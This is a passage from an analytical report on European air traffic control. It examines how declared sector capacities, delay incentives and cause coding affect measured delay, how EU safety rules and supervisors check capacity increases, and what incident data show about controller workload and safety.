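More controllers would reduce airlines' delays, but only after several years and with somewhat higher charges. Existing controllers would have more manageable rosters, though some might lose overtime pay. The strike rules that A4E wants would make airlines' schedules more reliable and weaken the unions' bargaining position. More accurate flight plans and less bunching would let providers use their existing capacity more fully, but the burden would fall on airlines.

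Raising the declared capacity would help airlines sooner than recruiting more controllers would, at almost no cost, and might earn the provider a bonus. Controllers would be worse off unless the work per flight had fallen enough to offset the additional aircraft.

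## Ways to lower measured delay, including a higher declared capacity

A provider that wants a lower delay figure can make room for more traffic, send some of it elsewhere, or let more flights into the same sectors. It can also try, without changing operations, to change how officials classify or judge the delay. Some of these responses add real capacity and others only change a number, and declaring a higher capacity can do either.

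### How much delay a higher limit removes

Suppose 50 flights an hour are due to enter a sector for two hours, followed by 30 an hour. The provider has declared a capacity of 40 flights an hour. During the peak, ten more flights arrive each hour than may enter, so 20 are waiting when it ends. The sector can then take ten waiting flights an hour on top of the 30 newly due, so the queue clears in another two hours. An average of ten flights are waiting over the four hours, so the total delay is 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes.

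If the provider declares 44 instead, the queue grows to only 12 flights and clears 51 minutes after the peak. Raising the limit by 10% therefore cuts the total delay by 57%, to about 1,030 minutes.

For a peak that lasts T hours, the general formula is:

delay in hours = ½ × T² × (peak demand − capacity) × (peak demand − later demand) ÷ (capacity − later demand)

A higher capacity makes the queue grow more slowly and clear faster, so delay falls much more steeply than capacity rises.

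| Declared capacity, flights per hour | Longest queue | Total delay, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 24 flights | 3,600 |
| 40 | 20 flights | 2,400 |
| 42 | 16 flights | 1,600 |
| 44 | 12 flights | about 1,030 |
| 46 | 8 flights | 600 |
| 50 | none | 0 |

Controllers handle 160 flights in the four hours whether the limit is 40 or 44 an hour. With the lower limit, they handle 40 every hour. With the higher one, they handle 44 an hour for nearly three hours and then 30 in the last hour, so their peak load is 10% higher. The delay figure does not measure whether they coped with that peak.

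The provider has other ways to deal with the same peak:

| Response | Delay, minutes | Load on the original team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit of 40 | 2,400 | 40 an hour for four hours |
| Split the sector | 0, if neither half exceeds its capacity | lower |
| Reroute ten flights an hour during the peak | 0 | 40 an hour for two hours |
| Declare 44 | about 1,030 | 44 an hour for nearly three hours |
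| Start the regulation an hour late | 600 | 50 in the first hour, then 40 for two hours |
| Do not regulate | 0 | 50 an hour for two hours |
| Record the delay as weather | 2,400 | 40 an hour for four hours |
| Obtain an easier target | 2,400 | 40 an hour for four hours |

### More sectors, new airspace and other routes

Splitting a sector is the most direct way to add capacity if the centre has another team available, but it works less well as sectors get smaller. In *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs*, Wangnick analysed minute-by-minute records of open sectors and flights at Maastricht, where he works. In 2017 the centre temporarily added a third layer to part of one sector group, giving the group seven sectors. Each carried so little traffic that the group held fewer aircraft on average than with six. In another group, a third layer helped raise the average above 50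 aircraft.

Wangnick concludes that in the densest airspace, adding controllers can no longer prevent delay at the busiest times. Instead, each team would need to handle more aircraft, for example with more automation. This is a serious argument for higher declared capacities, although it is based on one unusually busy and productive centre.

Redesigning the airspace can increase both the number of sectors and the traffic each can take. HungaroControl, the Hungarian provider, planned to divide sectors that each covered the whole country within one altitude band. It intended to raise the maximum number of open sectors from seven to nine, and expected each sector to accept more flights.

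Rerouting uses spare capacity in other sectors without adding any. In the summer of 2019, the Network Manager moved traffic away from congested areas. It estimated that this cut delay by 1.72 minutes per flight and added about 1.1 million nautical miles of flying, according to the Performance Review Body's *The interdependency between the environment and capacity KPIs* (2023). EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025) estimates that routes agreed in advance for stormy days saved at least 720,000 minutes in the summer of 2025. Airlines pay for the extra fuel, and the sectors that receive the flights get busier. Since 2025, the EU has monitored the extra distance flown when airlines accept rerouting proposals.

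### A higher limit or a later regulation

A provider may declare a higher capacity after a real improvement, such as NERL's electronic flight strips, or it may change only the declared number. The calculated delay is the same in either case.

A higher limit can reduce costs as well as delay. Between 2017 and 2019, the average number of aircraft in each open sector at Maastricht rose from 8.3 to 9.3. Wangnick found a smaller rise when he compared days with the same number of sectors open. He found that slightly higher capacities had allowed the centre to run a group of sectors as two or three large ones more often, instead of four or more small ones. Each open sector needs about 3.3 controllers on shift. A provider under pressure to cut costs therefore has a reason to raise declared capacities even if it has no delay to remove, because it can handle the same traffic with fewer sectors and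 fewer controllers.

In the example, regulating late lowers delay more than declaring a capacity of 44. If the flow management position waits an hour before it limits traffic to 40, delay falls by 75%, but the controllers must handle 50 flights in the first hour. Waiting can be sensible because traffic forecasts are uncertain, and an early regulation may delay flights to prevent a peak that never comes. It becomes dangerous if the peak comes and the centre has no spare team.

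The EU also monitors regulations that may be unnecessary, using a Network Manager indicator that tracks the average daily number of regulations causing less than 200 minutes of delay each. In the example, a limit of 49 flights an hour would cause about 126 minutes of delay, so it would count. The indicator doesn't separate small regulations that delay flights needlessly from those that keep a sector just below the point where controllers would struggle.

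### What the over-delivery indicator can detect

Declaring a higher capacity also raises the traffic level at which the over-delivery indicator registers excessive traffic. Under the annex that the European Commission adopted in 2024, the calculation divides regulated time into overlapping hours, with a new hour starting every 20 minutes. An hour counts if traffic is more than 10% above the declared capacity, so declaring 44 instead of 40 raises the threshold from 44 flights to just over 48.

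The indicator also excludes traffic that a provider regulates late or not at all. If the regulation starts an hour into the peak, the 50 flights in that first hour are 25% above the declared capacity, but they do not count as over-delivery because no regulation was in force. If the provider never regulates the sector, the indicator records no over-delivery there, however many aircraft enter it.

The indicator monitors the Network Manager across the whole area of the scheme, and no provider gains or loses money by it. This suits its original purpose, which is to check whether flow management delivers traffic at the rate providers asked for, not whether that rate is safe. The wording in the European Commission's 2019 regulation was practically identical, so the EU left this unchanged when it rewrote the annex.

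The EU could instead compare traffic with the capacity declared at the start of a reference period. Raising the declared capacity later would no longer hide excess traffic, but a provider that could handle more traffic because of better tools or simpler routes would appear to be overloading its controllers.

### Reasons to declare a low number

Providers also have reasons to declare less than their controllers can handle. The most defensible is that traffic under a regulation can still exceed the limit. If a team can handle 44 flights an hour and traffic often exceeds the declared rate by up to 10%, declaring 40 leaves the right margin. The reductions for waves of traffic and for unfamiliar sectors, described earlier, serve a similar purpose.

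The provider can easily use up these margins without anyone noticing. If it raises the declared capacity from 40 to 44, controllers will still cope on a day when traffic arrives evenly and on time, but they will struggle when 48 flights arrive.

A low declared capacity can also serve a provider's self-interest. Airlines bear most of the cost of delay, whereas the provider and its controllers are held responsible for a dangerous incident. Once a provider has reached its maximum penalty, further delay costs it nothing more. A low figure may also help it argue for more staff. The Network Operations Plan published in 2025 estimated for the first time how many sectors each centre would need to open in the coming summer, according to the Performance Review Commission's *PRR 2024 Performance Review Report* (2025). The estimates took existing declared capacities as given, so a centre that declares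 less per sector will appear to need more sectors, and more controllers to work them.

Wangnick's study shows why some apparent slack is unavoidable. Maastricht's sectors held about nine aircraft on average, while the limits that staff used for planning were nearly twice as high. He found that the centre was not wasting half its capacity. Departures run early or late, aircraft climb at different speeds, and controllers in neighbouring sectors change flights' routes, so the number of aircraft in a sector varied almost as much as if flights had arrived at random, despite regulation. In most sectors it closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate.

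In the example, if each flight spends 13.5 minutes in the sector, 40 flights an hour produce an average of nine aircraft at once, and 44 produce an average of 9.9. If the controllers can safely manage 18 aircraft and the number in the sector follows a Poisson distribution, it exceeds 18 for about 9 seconds an hour when the average is nine, and for about 23 seconds when it is 9.9. A 10% increase in traffic therefore nearly triples the time spent above the safe limit.

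In one real sector that Wangnick examined, the traffic count exceeded the sustainable limit 1.3% of the time and the peak limit 0.3% of the time. He concluded that a centre must keep its average count at about half the safe maximum, and recommended that the EU require providers to monitor how often they exceed their limits.

His finding compares the average and maximum numbers of aircraft in a sector at one centre. It does not show that the hourly figures are too low or that providers could safely double their declared capacities. More punctual departures would recover some of the unused half, but raising declared capacity would do so only if providers accepted excess traffic more often.

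### Delay causes, exceptional events and easier targets

The cause a provider records for a delay can affect its bonus or penalty, although recording a different cause cannot help it meet the EU delay target. Twelve states in the Single European Sky, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, have incentive schemes that exclude delay from weather, strikes and "other" causes, as does the United Kingdom. If every provider in Europe had been under such a scheme in 2024, the schemes would have excluded over 40% of the year's delay, which cost airlines almost €1.2 billion.

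The Network Manager's system can relabel delay even when nobody intends to deceive. When staff change the reason for a regulation while it is running, the system applies the new reason to all the delay since the regulation began. The Performance Review Commission gives the example of a regulation that lasts six hours because of a staff shortage and then one more because of weather, which the records will attribute entirely to weather. The commission thinks this very likely happens, because thunderstorms are most likely in the afternoon and evening, when a centre that is short of staff may already have a regulation in place.

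Between 2012 and 2024, delay attributed to weather rose from 866,000 minutes to 8.1 million, and delay attributed to "other" causes, a category meant for exceptional cases, rose from 103,000 minutes to nearly 1.1 million. In trials that ended in 2022, providers reported that they could reclassify more than 80% of the delay recorded as capacity or weather to show that staffing had been a factor, though not necessarily the only one.

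Rome recorded no staffing delay in 2024, although the Network Manager reported that staffing problems had significantly limited its capacity. Karlsruhe attributed only about 4% of its delay to staffing, while the Network Manager blamed a structural lack of staff. Both centres may have followed the rules, because providers normally record a long-term staff shortage as a lack of capacity. The Greek centres, by contrast, attributed 82% of their delay to staffing.

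Providers have now accepted a new code for capacity delay that they could have reduced with more controllers. The commission regrets that they have not agreed on anything similar for weather delay.

The commission's figures for the ten centres that limited traffic most in 2024 allow a rough check for deliberate relabelling. Six are in countries whose schemes exclude weather, and together they attributed 36% of their delay to it. The other four, in Hungary, Croatia, Greece and Serbia, also attributed 36% to weather. If centres were choosing delay codes for financial reasons, the share should be higher in the first six. The comparison shows no sign of large-scale gaming, but it cannot rule gaming out, because local weather differs and ten centres is a very small sample.

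A provider is much less likely to get delay excluded as an exceptional event. The European Commission's definition requires abnormally high delay from causes such as major storms, strikes or the closure of large areas of airspace. The Network Manager must also have activated the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell, which manages the response to major disruptions and which a provider cannot activate by itself.

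A provider can ask the Network Manager after the event to correct the recorded amount of a delay, its cause or the airspace it counts against. Reassigning a delay to the provider that caused it makes the local figures fairer but doesn't change the European total.

An easier target also changes a provider's result without changing its operations, as the Greek and Romanian proposals would have done. A state may request an easier target during a reference period if unforeseeable events have made the assumptions behind its plan significantly and lastingly wrong. The European Commission may agree only if the change is necessary and proportionate and the new target remains consistent with the Union-wide one.

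### What individual centres did

The Performance Review Commission compared capacity at individual control centres between an earlier year and 2024. It described changes in sector capacity in words, without giving flights per hour. The table covers six persistent bottlenecks and Belgrade. The column for flights per sector hour shows the change in traffic divided by the change in sector hours.

| Centre and earlier year | Sector capacity | Traffic | Sector hours | Flights per sector hour | Delay |
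|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, 2018 | significant increase in some sectors | +23% | −14% | +43% | +726% |
| Belgrade, 2019 | general increase | +29% | +7% | +21% | +1,132% |
| Reims, 2017 | slight increase | +11% | −6% | +18% | +422% |
| Marseille, 2019 | slight increase in summer 2024 | +3% | +11% | −7% | −27% |
| Karlsruhe, 2017 | some up, some down | almost unchanged | −17% | about +20% | +70% |
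| Athens and Makedonia, 2022 | no change | +20% | +3% | +17% | +661% |
| Paris, 2017 | slight reduction | −5% | −29% | +34% | +418% |

Capacity per sector rose at four of the seven centres and barely changed or fluctuated at the others. Marseille was the only centre where sector hours grew faster than traffic, and the only one where delay fell.

Flights per sector hour rose at all the others, including by 43% at Budapest. Like flights per controller hour, this average can rise without any increase in the peak load. For example, when a centre merges two sectors, a flight that used to cross both needs only one team. But the average also rose at Paris, where sector capacity fell slightly, so each open sector can get busier on average even when its limit does not rise.

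The commission also compared 2024 with 2023 for twelve centres. Sector capacity rose at five of them, including Budapest and Zagreb. Reims, Paris and Munich restored capacity that they had reduced earlier. Three others made no change. Rome cut its capacity while traffic grew by 15%, and its delay rose to 37 times the 2023 level.

Munich reduced its declared capacities in 2023 to introduce a new air traffic control system. In 2024 it partly restored them, and delay fell by 58% even though traffic grew and sector hours fell by 3%. This is the clearest case in which raising declared capacity itself seems to have reduced measured delay. The increase was probably justified, since controllers had had a year to learn the system.

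Delay in Paris fell by 60%. Paris had also restored capacity and opened its sectors for 10% more hours, but a drop in delay from strikes and technical failures, from 1.1 million minutes to 18,000, more than accounts for the improvement. A drop in delay from the same causes also more than accounts for the 32% fall in Marseille that year.

CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic* reports that providers across the EU scheme increased the maximum number of sectors open by 7% in 2024 and total sector hours by 2%. Flights increased by 5.2%, more than sector hours did. ERA's *Network Manager Summer 2025 planning* (2025) reports that 40% of Europe's centres planned to increase capacity for 2025, 41% to keep the same sector openings and 19% to reduce them. Karlsruhe, Budapest, Marseille and Zagreb, the four centres with the most delay in 2024, were among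 those planning an increase.

Delay fell in the summer of 2025. *Summer 2025*, by the providers' association CANSO, credits better sector openings, improved rosters and new procedures for bad weather, among other measures. The Network Manager had started checking whether centres opened the sectors they had promised, and EUROCONTROL (2025) published the results in a weekly briefing in September. Marseille was still short of available sectors that October, according to EUROCONTROL (2025). EUROCONTROL wanted higher sector capacities for 2026 and expected them to come from better airspace design, more controllers and wider use of datalink, which replaces some radio calls with text messages. The increases would be real if these improvements came first. In the summer of 2026 Europe handled more flights with less ATFM delay, according to *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*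 on the German aviation site airliners.de.

### Whether high delay means that the limits held

Delay depends on the gap between traffic and capacity, so it can stay high while both rise. Delay has stayed far above the EU target for years, but this does not show that the limits mostly held, even though a provider could have removed much of the delay by declaring higher capacities.

If peak demand in the example grows from 50 flights an hour to 55 and the provider raises its declared capacity from 40 to 44, total delay is about 2,360 minutes, almost the same as the original 2,400. Someone who saw only the delay figures would not know that the controllers' limit had risen by 10%. This can happen in practice, since declared capacities rose at Budapest and Belgrade while delay at both increased many times over.

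The same caution applies when delay falls. Delay per flight fell by 21% in 2025 while traffic grew by 4.3%, according to EUROCONTROL's *Preparing European aviation for busy summer traffic 2026* (2026). But weather delay also fell, and providers may have opened more sectors, raised their limits or both.

High delay supports the weaker conclusion that providers have not raised their declared capacity as far as they would if avoiding delay were their only concern. Rome lowered its capacity in a year of rapid traffic growth, and the Greek centres kept theirs unchanged while delay rose more than sevenfold. The reason may have been safety rules, the controllers' own judgement or a penalty that had already reached its maximum.

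The commission describes more increases than reductions in declared capacity at individual centres. Some increases only restored earlier levels, and others may reflect better tools or airspace. The commission does not give the size of each change or the reason for it, so its descriptions cannot show whether pressure to reduce delay pushed any limit beyond what controllers could safely handle.

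## Safety rules meant to keep the limit from being traded away

The delay formula rewards increases in declared capacity whether they are justified or unsafe, so Europe relies on separate safety rules to distinguish between them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts most of these rules, and national authorities enforce them.

### Why safety earns no bonus

The performance scheme has a safety target but no financial bonus or penalty tied to it. In its 2019 regulation, the European Commission justified this only by the overriding importance of safety, but there are also practical reasons. A bonus for having few incidents would reward a provider whose controllers reported fewer of them. If there were a penalty, a provider might choose to pay it rather than meet the target.

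Serious incidents are also too rare for a yearly count to be a good measure of performance. A provider that averages four a year, each independent of the others, would by chance alone record two or fewer in about one year in four, and six or more in about one year in five. If bonuses and penalties depended on the count, the provider would collect some and pay others with no change in its underlying safety.

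The argument against leaving safety out of the financial incentives is that the remaining incentives all favour higher capacity. A manager considering raising a sector's limit from 40 to 44 flights an hour can estimate the effect on the delay bonus, but the lost safety margin does not appear in the accounts. Leaving safety out works if the safe limit is a firm constraint that nobody may exceed for any gain. Declared capacity is a weak constraint because the provider that would gain from a higher limit also estimates the safe limit.

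The EU could pay the delay bonus only after an independent review of any increase in declared capacity. This condition would not reward anyone for hiding incidents.

Controllers' organisations would rather abolish the incentives. In *The Human Dimension* (2017), IFATCA complains that some providers earned bonuses without contributing to the EU-wide targets. ATCEUC's position paper on RP3 called for the EU to monitor capacity without binding targets or payments. The Commission kept both in the 2019 regulation, but promised to coordinate with EASA on safety and to consider how the targets affect one another.

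### What the safety management score measures

The safety target is a score for how well a provider manages safety. Providers answer a questionnaire on five objectives: safety culture, policy, risk management, assurance (checking that safety measures work) and promotion (training and sharing lessons). The weakest answer on each objective sets its level, from A to D, with D the highest. For 2029, the Performance Review Body proposed level D for risk management and C for the other four.

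A provider with a high score should have procedures for noticing that a higher declared capacity creates a risk, assessing that risk and monitoring what happens afterwards. But the score does not test whether the declared capacity is safe. Two providers could both reach level D even if one declared 40 flights an hour and the other declared 50 for an identical sector. The Performance Review Body acknowledges that the questionnaire is not designed to deal with individual safety issues, which it leaves to EASA.

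The targets have sometimes been easy to meet. In 2015, the first year of RP2, 30 of 31 providers had reached the target for safety culture. By the end of the period all 31 had reached it, and 28 had also met the targets for the other objectives. The EU made the questionnaire harder for RP3, and by 2022 only 16 of 36 providers had met all the new targets. Another revision for RP4 was expected to lower most scores by a level again. These revisions keep the targets demanding, but they make it hard to tell whether a provider's safety management has improved or worsened over a decade.

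The planned RP4 questionnaire puts more emphasis on fatigue, human performance and the management of change. It also includes a sixth objective, on how a provider handles the safety effects of its other targets. This objective comes closest to assessing whether pressure to reduce delay has influenced declared capacity, but it is the only one for which the body proposed no target.

The body warned that the drive for better environmental and capacity results "may put pressure on established safety margins", particularly through changes to operating procedures, and it presented the safety targets as a control on this pressure. Europe's aviation safety plan, which EASA prepares, also lists commercial pressure on providers and the workload and fatigue of controllers on congested routes as issues to address.

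Unions doubt that the score is enough. ETF's *Safe and sustainable European sky* argues that nobody has clearly established how to measure safety in the scheme. It proposes an annual safety report based on compulsory interviews, including with staff representatives, and a separate indicator for how well providers manage change. Interviews could reveal that controllers find a particular limit too high, which a general questionnaire would probably miss. The planned RP4 questionnaire partly meets ETF's proposals, with stricter requirements for managing change.

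### Whether a higher number counts as a change

Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, requires a provider to assess safety when it changes its "functional system", meaning the procedures, people and equipment that deliver the service. Under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), the assessment must be the same whether the provider wants the change for business reasons or to improve safety.

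The provider has to set out its argument and evidence in a document called a safety case, and a wish to reduce delay would not count as evidence. EASA gives an acceptable staff workload as one example of what a safety case may specify. To raise a limit from 40 flights an hour to 44, a provider might define that workload, show through simulations or trials that controllers stay within it at 44, and explain how it will check this once the new limit is in use.

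The definition of a functional system does not settle whether a declared capacity is part of it. The most direct guidance is *Change Determination Process* (2008), a EUROCONTROL document written under earlier rules. It lists routine events that need no further safety assessment, including opening an existing sector and making a planned change in declared capacity within the maximum for that type of sector.

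The list does not mention raising the maximum. Under the document's general procedure, however, an event outside the provider's established way of operating counts as a change if it affects matters such as controllers' working methods. The provider must treat the event as a change unless it can explain why the event has no such effect. Going from 40 to 44 would therefore be routine in a sector with a maximum of 44, but would probably require an assessment in a sector with a maximum of 40.

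A French test for the current regulation leads to a similar answer. Barkat's *Notion de changement apporté au système fonctionnel d'un prestataire de service* advises providers to ask whether a change could create a new safety requirement, alter an existing one or undermine the evidence that one is met. If so, they very probably have to notify the authority. A safety case that relies on 40 flights an hour would no longer hold at 44, so a provider raising the limit to 44 would very probably have to notify the authority.

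This test is much weaker if no safety case mentions the limit. *Change Determination Process* notes that many air traffic systems are older than formal safety management, and that often the only evidence of their safety is that they have worked for years. So a provider may have no written assumption that a higher limit would contradict.

Raising a limit above an established maximum should therefore normally count as a change, but raising it up to that maximum need not. This distinction is useful in practice because centres often adjust their limits, as Maastricht did with Luxembourg High. Barkat warns that too strict a reading of "change" would swamp authorities with notifications, while too loose a reading would hide important changes. But a provider that has set a generous maximum can raise its limit to that level without a new assessment.

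### Who checks the assessment

The provider remains responsible for the assessment even if another organisation carries it out. According to EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), the provider must notify the authority of a planned change, and the authority then decides whether to review the argument. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1315/2007* (2007), since repealed, authorities had to review the argument for any change whose hazards fell into the two most severe classes.

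Reviewing only some changes lets an authority focus on the riskiest ones, but a modest increase in declared capacity may not look risky. Romania's aviation authority, AACR, separates changes that it must approve in advance from routine changes that it does not examine. If an authority treats capacity increases as routine, several small ones could add up to a large one that nobody outside the provider has checked.

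EASA's guidance requires a large provider to have a safety manager who is independent of line management and answers directly to the top of the organisation. That should protect someone who objects to a higher limit. But the safety review board, which oversees safety at the highest level, consists of the chief accountable executive and the heads of departments, who may also have to answer for delay and cost.

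### Traffic that exceeds the limit before anyone changes it

The required assessment of a change can also come after the change has already happened in practice. As traffic recovered from the 2009 recession, Maastricht raised its monitoring values. One busy Belgian sector had a published value of 50 flights an hour, but controllers were usually handling around 60, according to International Airport Review's *Greater focus on capacity as air traffic growth returns*. A workload evaluation concluded that the centre could safely make the increase official.

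Measurements from real traffic are good evidence, arguably better than a simulation. But by then the practice was established, and an unfavourable evaluation would have forced the centre to restrict traffic it was already accepting.

*Safety Support for Operational Efficiency* (Kovacova, 2019), an article in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, describes an internal audit at a control centre where traffic in some sectors exceeded the maximum by 25%, and sometimes reached double that maximum. Controllers complained of stress and workload. Supervisors confirmed the excess demand, and both groups said some of the limits were out of date.

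Kovacova says the findings led to a tense discussion, because managers wanted figures as well as the staff's impressions. The safety unit compared traffic with automatic warnings that aircraft were getting too close. One warning used thresholds of five nautical miles and 90 seconds, and another, which triggered sooner, used six nautical miles and 120 seconds. Kovacova reports that overload produced more of the early warnings, which led to more serious warnings and in some cases to aircraft losing the required separation. The published graphs are illustrative, so they do not show how strong the relationship was.

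Management then commissioned a new capacity study from EUROCONTROL. After three years of work, the centre had redesigned its sectors, changed its procedures and set new limits, some of them higher than before, which allowed it to handle more traffic. The safety process worked in the end, but the written maximum had not prevented the overload. A rule that applies when a provider changes its limit has no effect when traffic exceeds an unchanged limit.

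### Fatigue, stress and rosters

A sector's capacity depends on how alert its controllers are. A team may handle 44 flights in one hour but struggle with the same number in its third hour without a break, or at the end of a run of night shifts.

Regulation 2017/373 requires providers to have policies on controllers' stress and fatigue. Their rostering systems must specify, among other things, the maximum number of consecutive working days, the longest duty period, the longest time a controller may work without a break and the minimum rest between duties. Providers must consult controllers or their representatives on these systems.

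The regulation does not set the values, so a provider short of staff can choose a roster close to what its controllers can tolerate, just as it can declare a high capacity. The two choices might each be safe alone but unsafe together. *Change Determination Process* recommends a shorter type of safety assessment for a new roster scheme, and none for a monthly roster that follows existing rules. Following these recommendations would not necessarily reveal that a provider had raised its sector limits since it last assessed its rosters.

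IFATCA reported in 2017 that some control towers had one person working for seven hours without a break, and that providers had sometimes introduced such practices without proper safety management. These accounts came from its member associations and describe towers before the current rostering rules, so they do not show how en-route centres work today. IFATCA accepted at the time that the performance targets had not harmed safety. It proposed monitoring overtime and keeping 5% more operational staff than needed, so that controllers would have time for training.

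The rules may still change. IFATCA's *C.3.1 SESAR EASA* lists a representative on a controller fatigue task force as part of the federation's work on EASA rules. But EASA's *Opinion No 05/2026* (2026), a regular update of the air traffic rules, is largely about aligning them with new international standards for weather services.

### Restricting traffic on the day

Even if the declared capacity is too high, staff on duty can keep traffic below it. A controller can refuse a pilot's request for a shortcut, put aircraft in a holding pattern, or ask a neighbouring sector to stop sending flights for a while. A supervisor can open another sector if a team is available, or ask for a flow regulation. International rules require a control unit that cannot accept more traffic to tell the flow managers and the neighbouring units. ETF describes delay as mainly a symptom of the system's protection against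 overload.

This is the most immediate safeguard, but a flow regulation can hold only aircraft that have not taken off. If flights reach a sector an hour after departure, a supervisor who requests a regulation at 9:00 cannot reduce the number entering before 10:00. Until then, staff have to reroute aircraft or hold them in the air, which adds work for them or for neighbouring sectors when traffic is already heavy.

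The declared capacity also determines who has to act. If the limit is 40, the flow management position has a reason to restrict traffic before the forty-first flight arrives, but if it is 44, a controller who finds 42 flights too many has to recognise the problem and ask for help, perhaps while already overloaded. The resulting restriction will add to the provider's delay, and colleagues may have coped with 44 the day before.

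### Protected reports

Controllers can report afterwards that a limit was too high. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory for many dangerous events and allows voluntary reports of other concerns. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes these reports reveal, except in cases such as deliberate misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. EASA tells providers that the purpose of reporting is to improve safety, not to blame individuals.

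A cluster of overload reports after a limit rises from 40 to 44 would give the provider good reason to reverse the increase. At Kovacova's centre, voluntary reports contributed to the case for new limits. But protecting people who report from punishment does not oblige managers to agree with them, and controllers used to heavy traffic may no longer think to report it. The provider, which raised the limit, also receives most reports first and can interpret them before anyone else does.

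### How independent the supervisors are

National supervisory authorities are supposed to correct for this conflict of interest. They can inspect providers and demand data from them. The EU first required these authorities to be independent of providers in 2004, but it required only that their functions be separate, so a state could keep both within the same administration. In France, the provider DSNA and the safety authority DSAC are both parts of the civil aviation administration, DGAC. Different officials run and oversee the service, but they have a common superior.

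Some authorities also have two tasks that can conflict. Finland's Traficom both supervises aviation safety and sets the parameters for its provider's delay bonus. It therefore knows enough to question a sudden improvement in delay, but it also has a reason to welcome one.

ATCEUC objects mainly that the European Commission proposes the performance rules, approves the national plans and can impose corrective measures. The unions consider this a breach of the separation of powers and want the main decisions made by national regulators, which they say know local conditions best. That could produce more realistic delay targets, but it would give more power to the authorities closest to the providers. The 2019 regulation left the Commission's power over targets in place, so the Commission can require a state to aim for less delay, but the national authority still decides whether to examine the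 higher sector limits that might achieve it.

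## Evidence on whether the pressure reduces safety

The argument that delay and cost targets endanger flights combines three claims: that the targets make controllers handle more aircraft at once, that controllers with more aircraft make more errors, and that flying in Europe is less safe as a result. Each could be true without the next. Better tools may keep controllers from making more errors when traffic increases, and colleagues or cockpit warnings may catch any extra errors in time.

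Controllers handle more traffic than they used to, and certain errors seem to be more common under heavy load. But it is unclear how much of the load comes from the targets, and accidents involving air traffic control are so rare that even a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for years.

### Whether the targets have raised the load

Flight hours per controller hour rose by 19% between 2012 and 2023. The Performance Review Commission calculates that the number of working controllers grew by 3.3% over the same years, while the average controller spent 0.7% fewer hours on duty.

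Wangnick's records from Maastricht come closer to showing the busiest minutes, which the 19% figure cannot show. How often traffic in one sector exceeded its planning limits depended heavily on the method of counting:

| How he counted aircraft | Share of time above the sustainable limit | Seconds per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight present at any point in a given minute | 1.3% | 47 |
| Flights weighted by the part of the minute they spent in the sector | 0.30% | 11 |
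| The weighted count averaged over five minutes | 0.17% | 6 |

All three rows describe the same traffic. The limits also include a margin for late changes, so traffic that briefly exceeds them is not necessarily an overload. A regulator that wanted to monitor overload would have to require every provider to use the same method. Otherwise, providers could improve their results by choosing a different one.

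Neither set of figures shows why the load rose. Economic growth could have increased traffic, and better displays and conflict warnings could have let controllers handle more of it. To attribute part of the rise to the targets, a researcher would have to show that providers with more to gain from low delay raised their limits further than other providers did. The centre-by-centre comparisons described earlier do not group providers by how much they stand to gain.

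### Whether higher load causes more errors

EUROCONTROL reviews Europe's most serious incidents each year with the providers involved. *NM Top 5 Safety Priorities* (Blajev, 2025) analysed 291 incidents from 2024, supplied by 33 providers. Of these, 97 were losses of minimum separation between aircraft en route, 147 were such losses nearer to airports, and 47 were runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle was on a runway when it should not have been.

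High workload or overload was a reported factor in 16 of the 97 en-route incidents. This does not show that high workload is dangerous, because there is no figure for how much traffic controllers handle under high workload without incident. The table shows what the 16 incidents would mean under different assumptions.

| Assumed share of flight time under high workload | Incident rate under high workload, compared with other times |
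|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 times as high |
| 10% | 1.8 times as high |
| 16.5% | the same |
| 30% | about half as high |

High workload could therefore nearly quadruple the risk or not increase it at all. The true share of incidents with high workload may also be higher than 16 in 97, since the records describe the controller's workload in only 25 cases.

The type of error is more informative. In half of the en-route incidents, a controller cleared or instructed one aircraft while overlooking another close by, which Blajev calls a "blind spot". This happened in 13 of the 16 incidents with high workload and in 37 of the other 81. A difference that large would arise by chance about one or two times in a hundred. It also makes sense because a busy controller has less time to check the surrounding traffic before speaking. But investigators may be more likely to ask about workload when a controller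 has missed something obvious, which would exaggerate the connection.

There is less evidence that busy controllers are worse at recovering from their errors. Twelve of the 16 high-workload incidents got past every defence that depends on controllers, compared with 50 of the other 81. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Low workload carries risks too. Controllers had too little to do in four of the en-route incidents, and in two of those only luck prevented a collision. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but EASA seems to have become more concerned about low workload. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2025) listed "Heavy workload and misaligned tasks" as a safety issue, and the *EPAS* (2026) renamed it "Workload extremes". If both extremes are dangerous, a lower declared capacity is not always safer, particularly in a sector that is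 already quiet for much of the day.

Opening more sectors may also create safety risks. In ten of the 50 blind-spot incidents, at least one of the aircraft was outside the controller's own sector. In 17, the display showed an aircraft in the colour used for traffic that does not concern the controller. Smaller sectors have more traffic near their boundaries, so a split that reduces the number of aircraft per team may create more such situations. Nine of the 97 en-route incidents involved one controller taking over from another, which also happens when a supervisor splits a sector. Splitting may still be a good response to overload, but its benefit is probably smaller than the fall in aircraft per team suggests.

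Other evidence points in the same direction but does not reliably measure the size of the effect. Kovacova's audit, described earlier, linked overload to more conflict warnings at one control centre but published only illustrative graphs. The European research project ASCOS modelled how congestion and long delays affect the probability of safety incidents. Controller workload was one input to the model, so the results depend on an assumed link between workload and error and cannot test it.

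For 2025, Blajev recommended that EUROCONTROL keep blind spots among its top five safety priorities but only monitor high workload. The incidents seem to support this. Most had no reported connection with overload, and 17 of the 18 resolved only by luck involved aircraft entering restricted airspace.

### What has happened to safety in Europe

According to the Performance Review Commission, air traffic management did not contribute to any reported accident involving aircraft above 2,250 kg in the EUROCONTROL area between 2020 and 2023. In 2019, it contributed directly to one accident. The commission counts a contribution as direct if the accident would not have happened without it, and as indirect if it only increased the risk.

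Reported incidents rose in 2023, especially losses of separation. The number of serious incidents was still below its 2019 level, but so was traffic. The commission's traffic figures imply that there were about 8.4% fewer flights in 2023 than in 2019, which allows a rough estimate of the change per flight:

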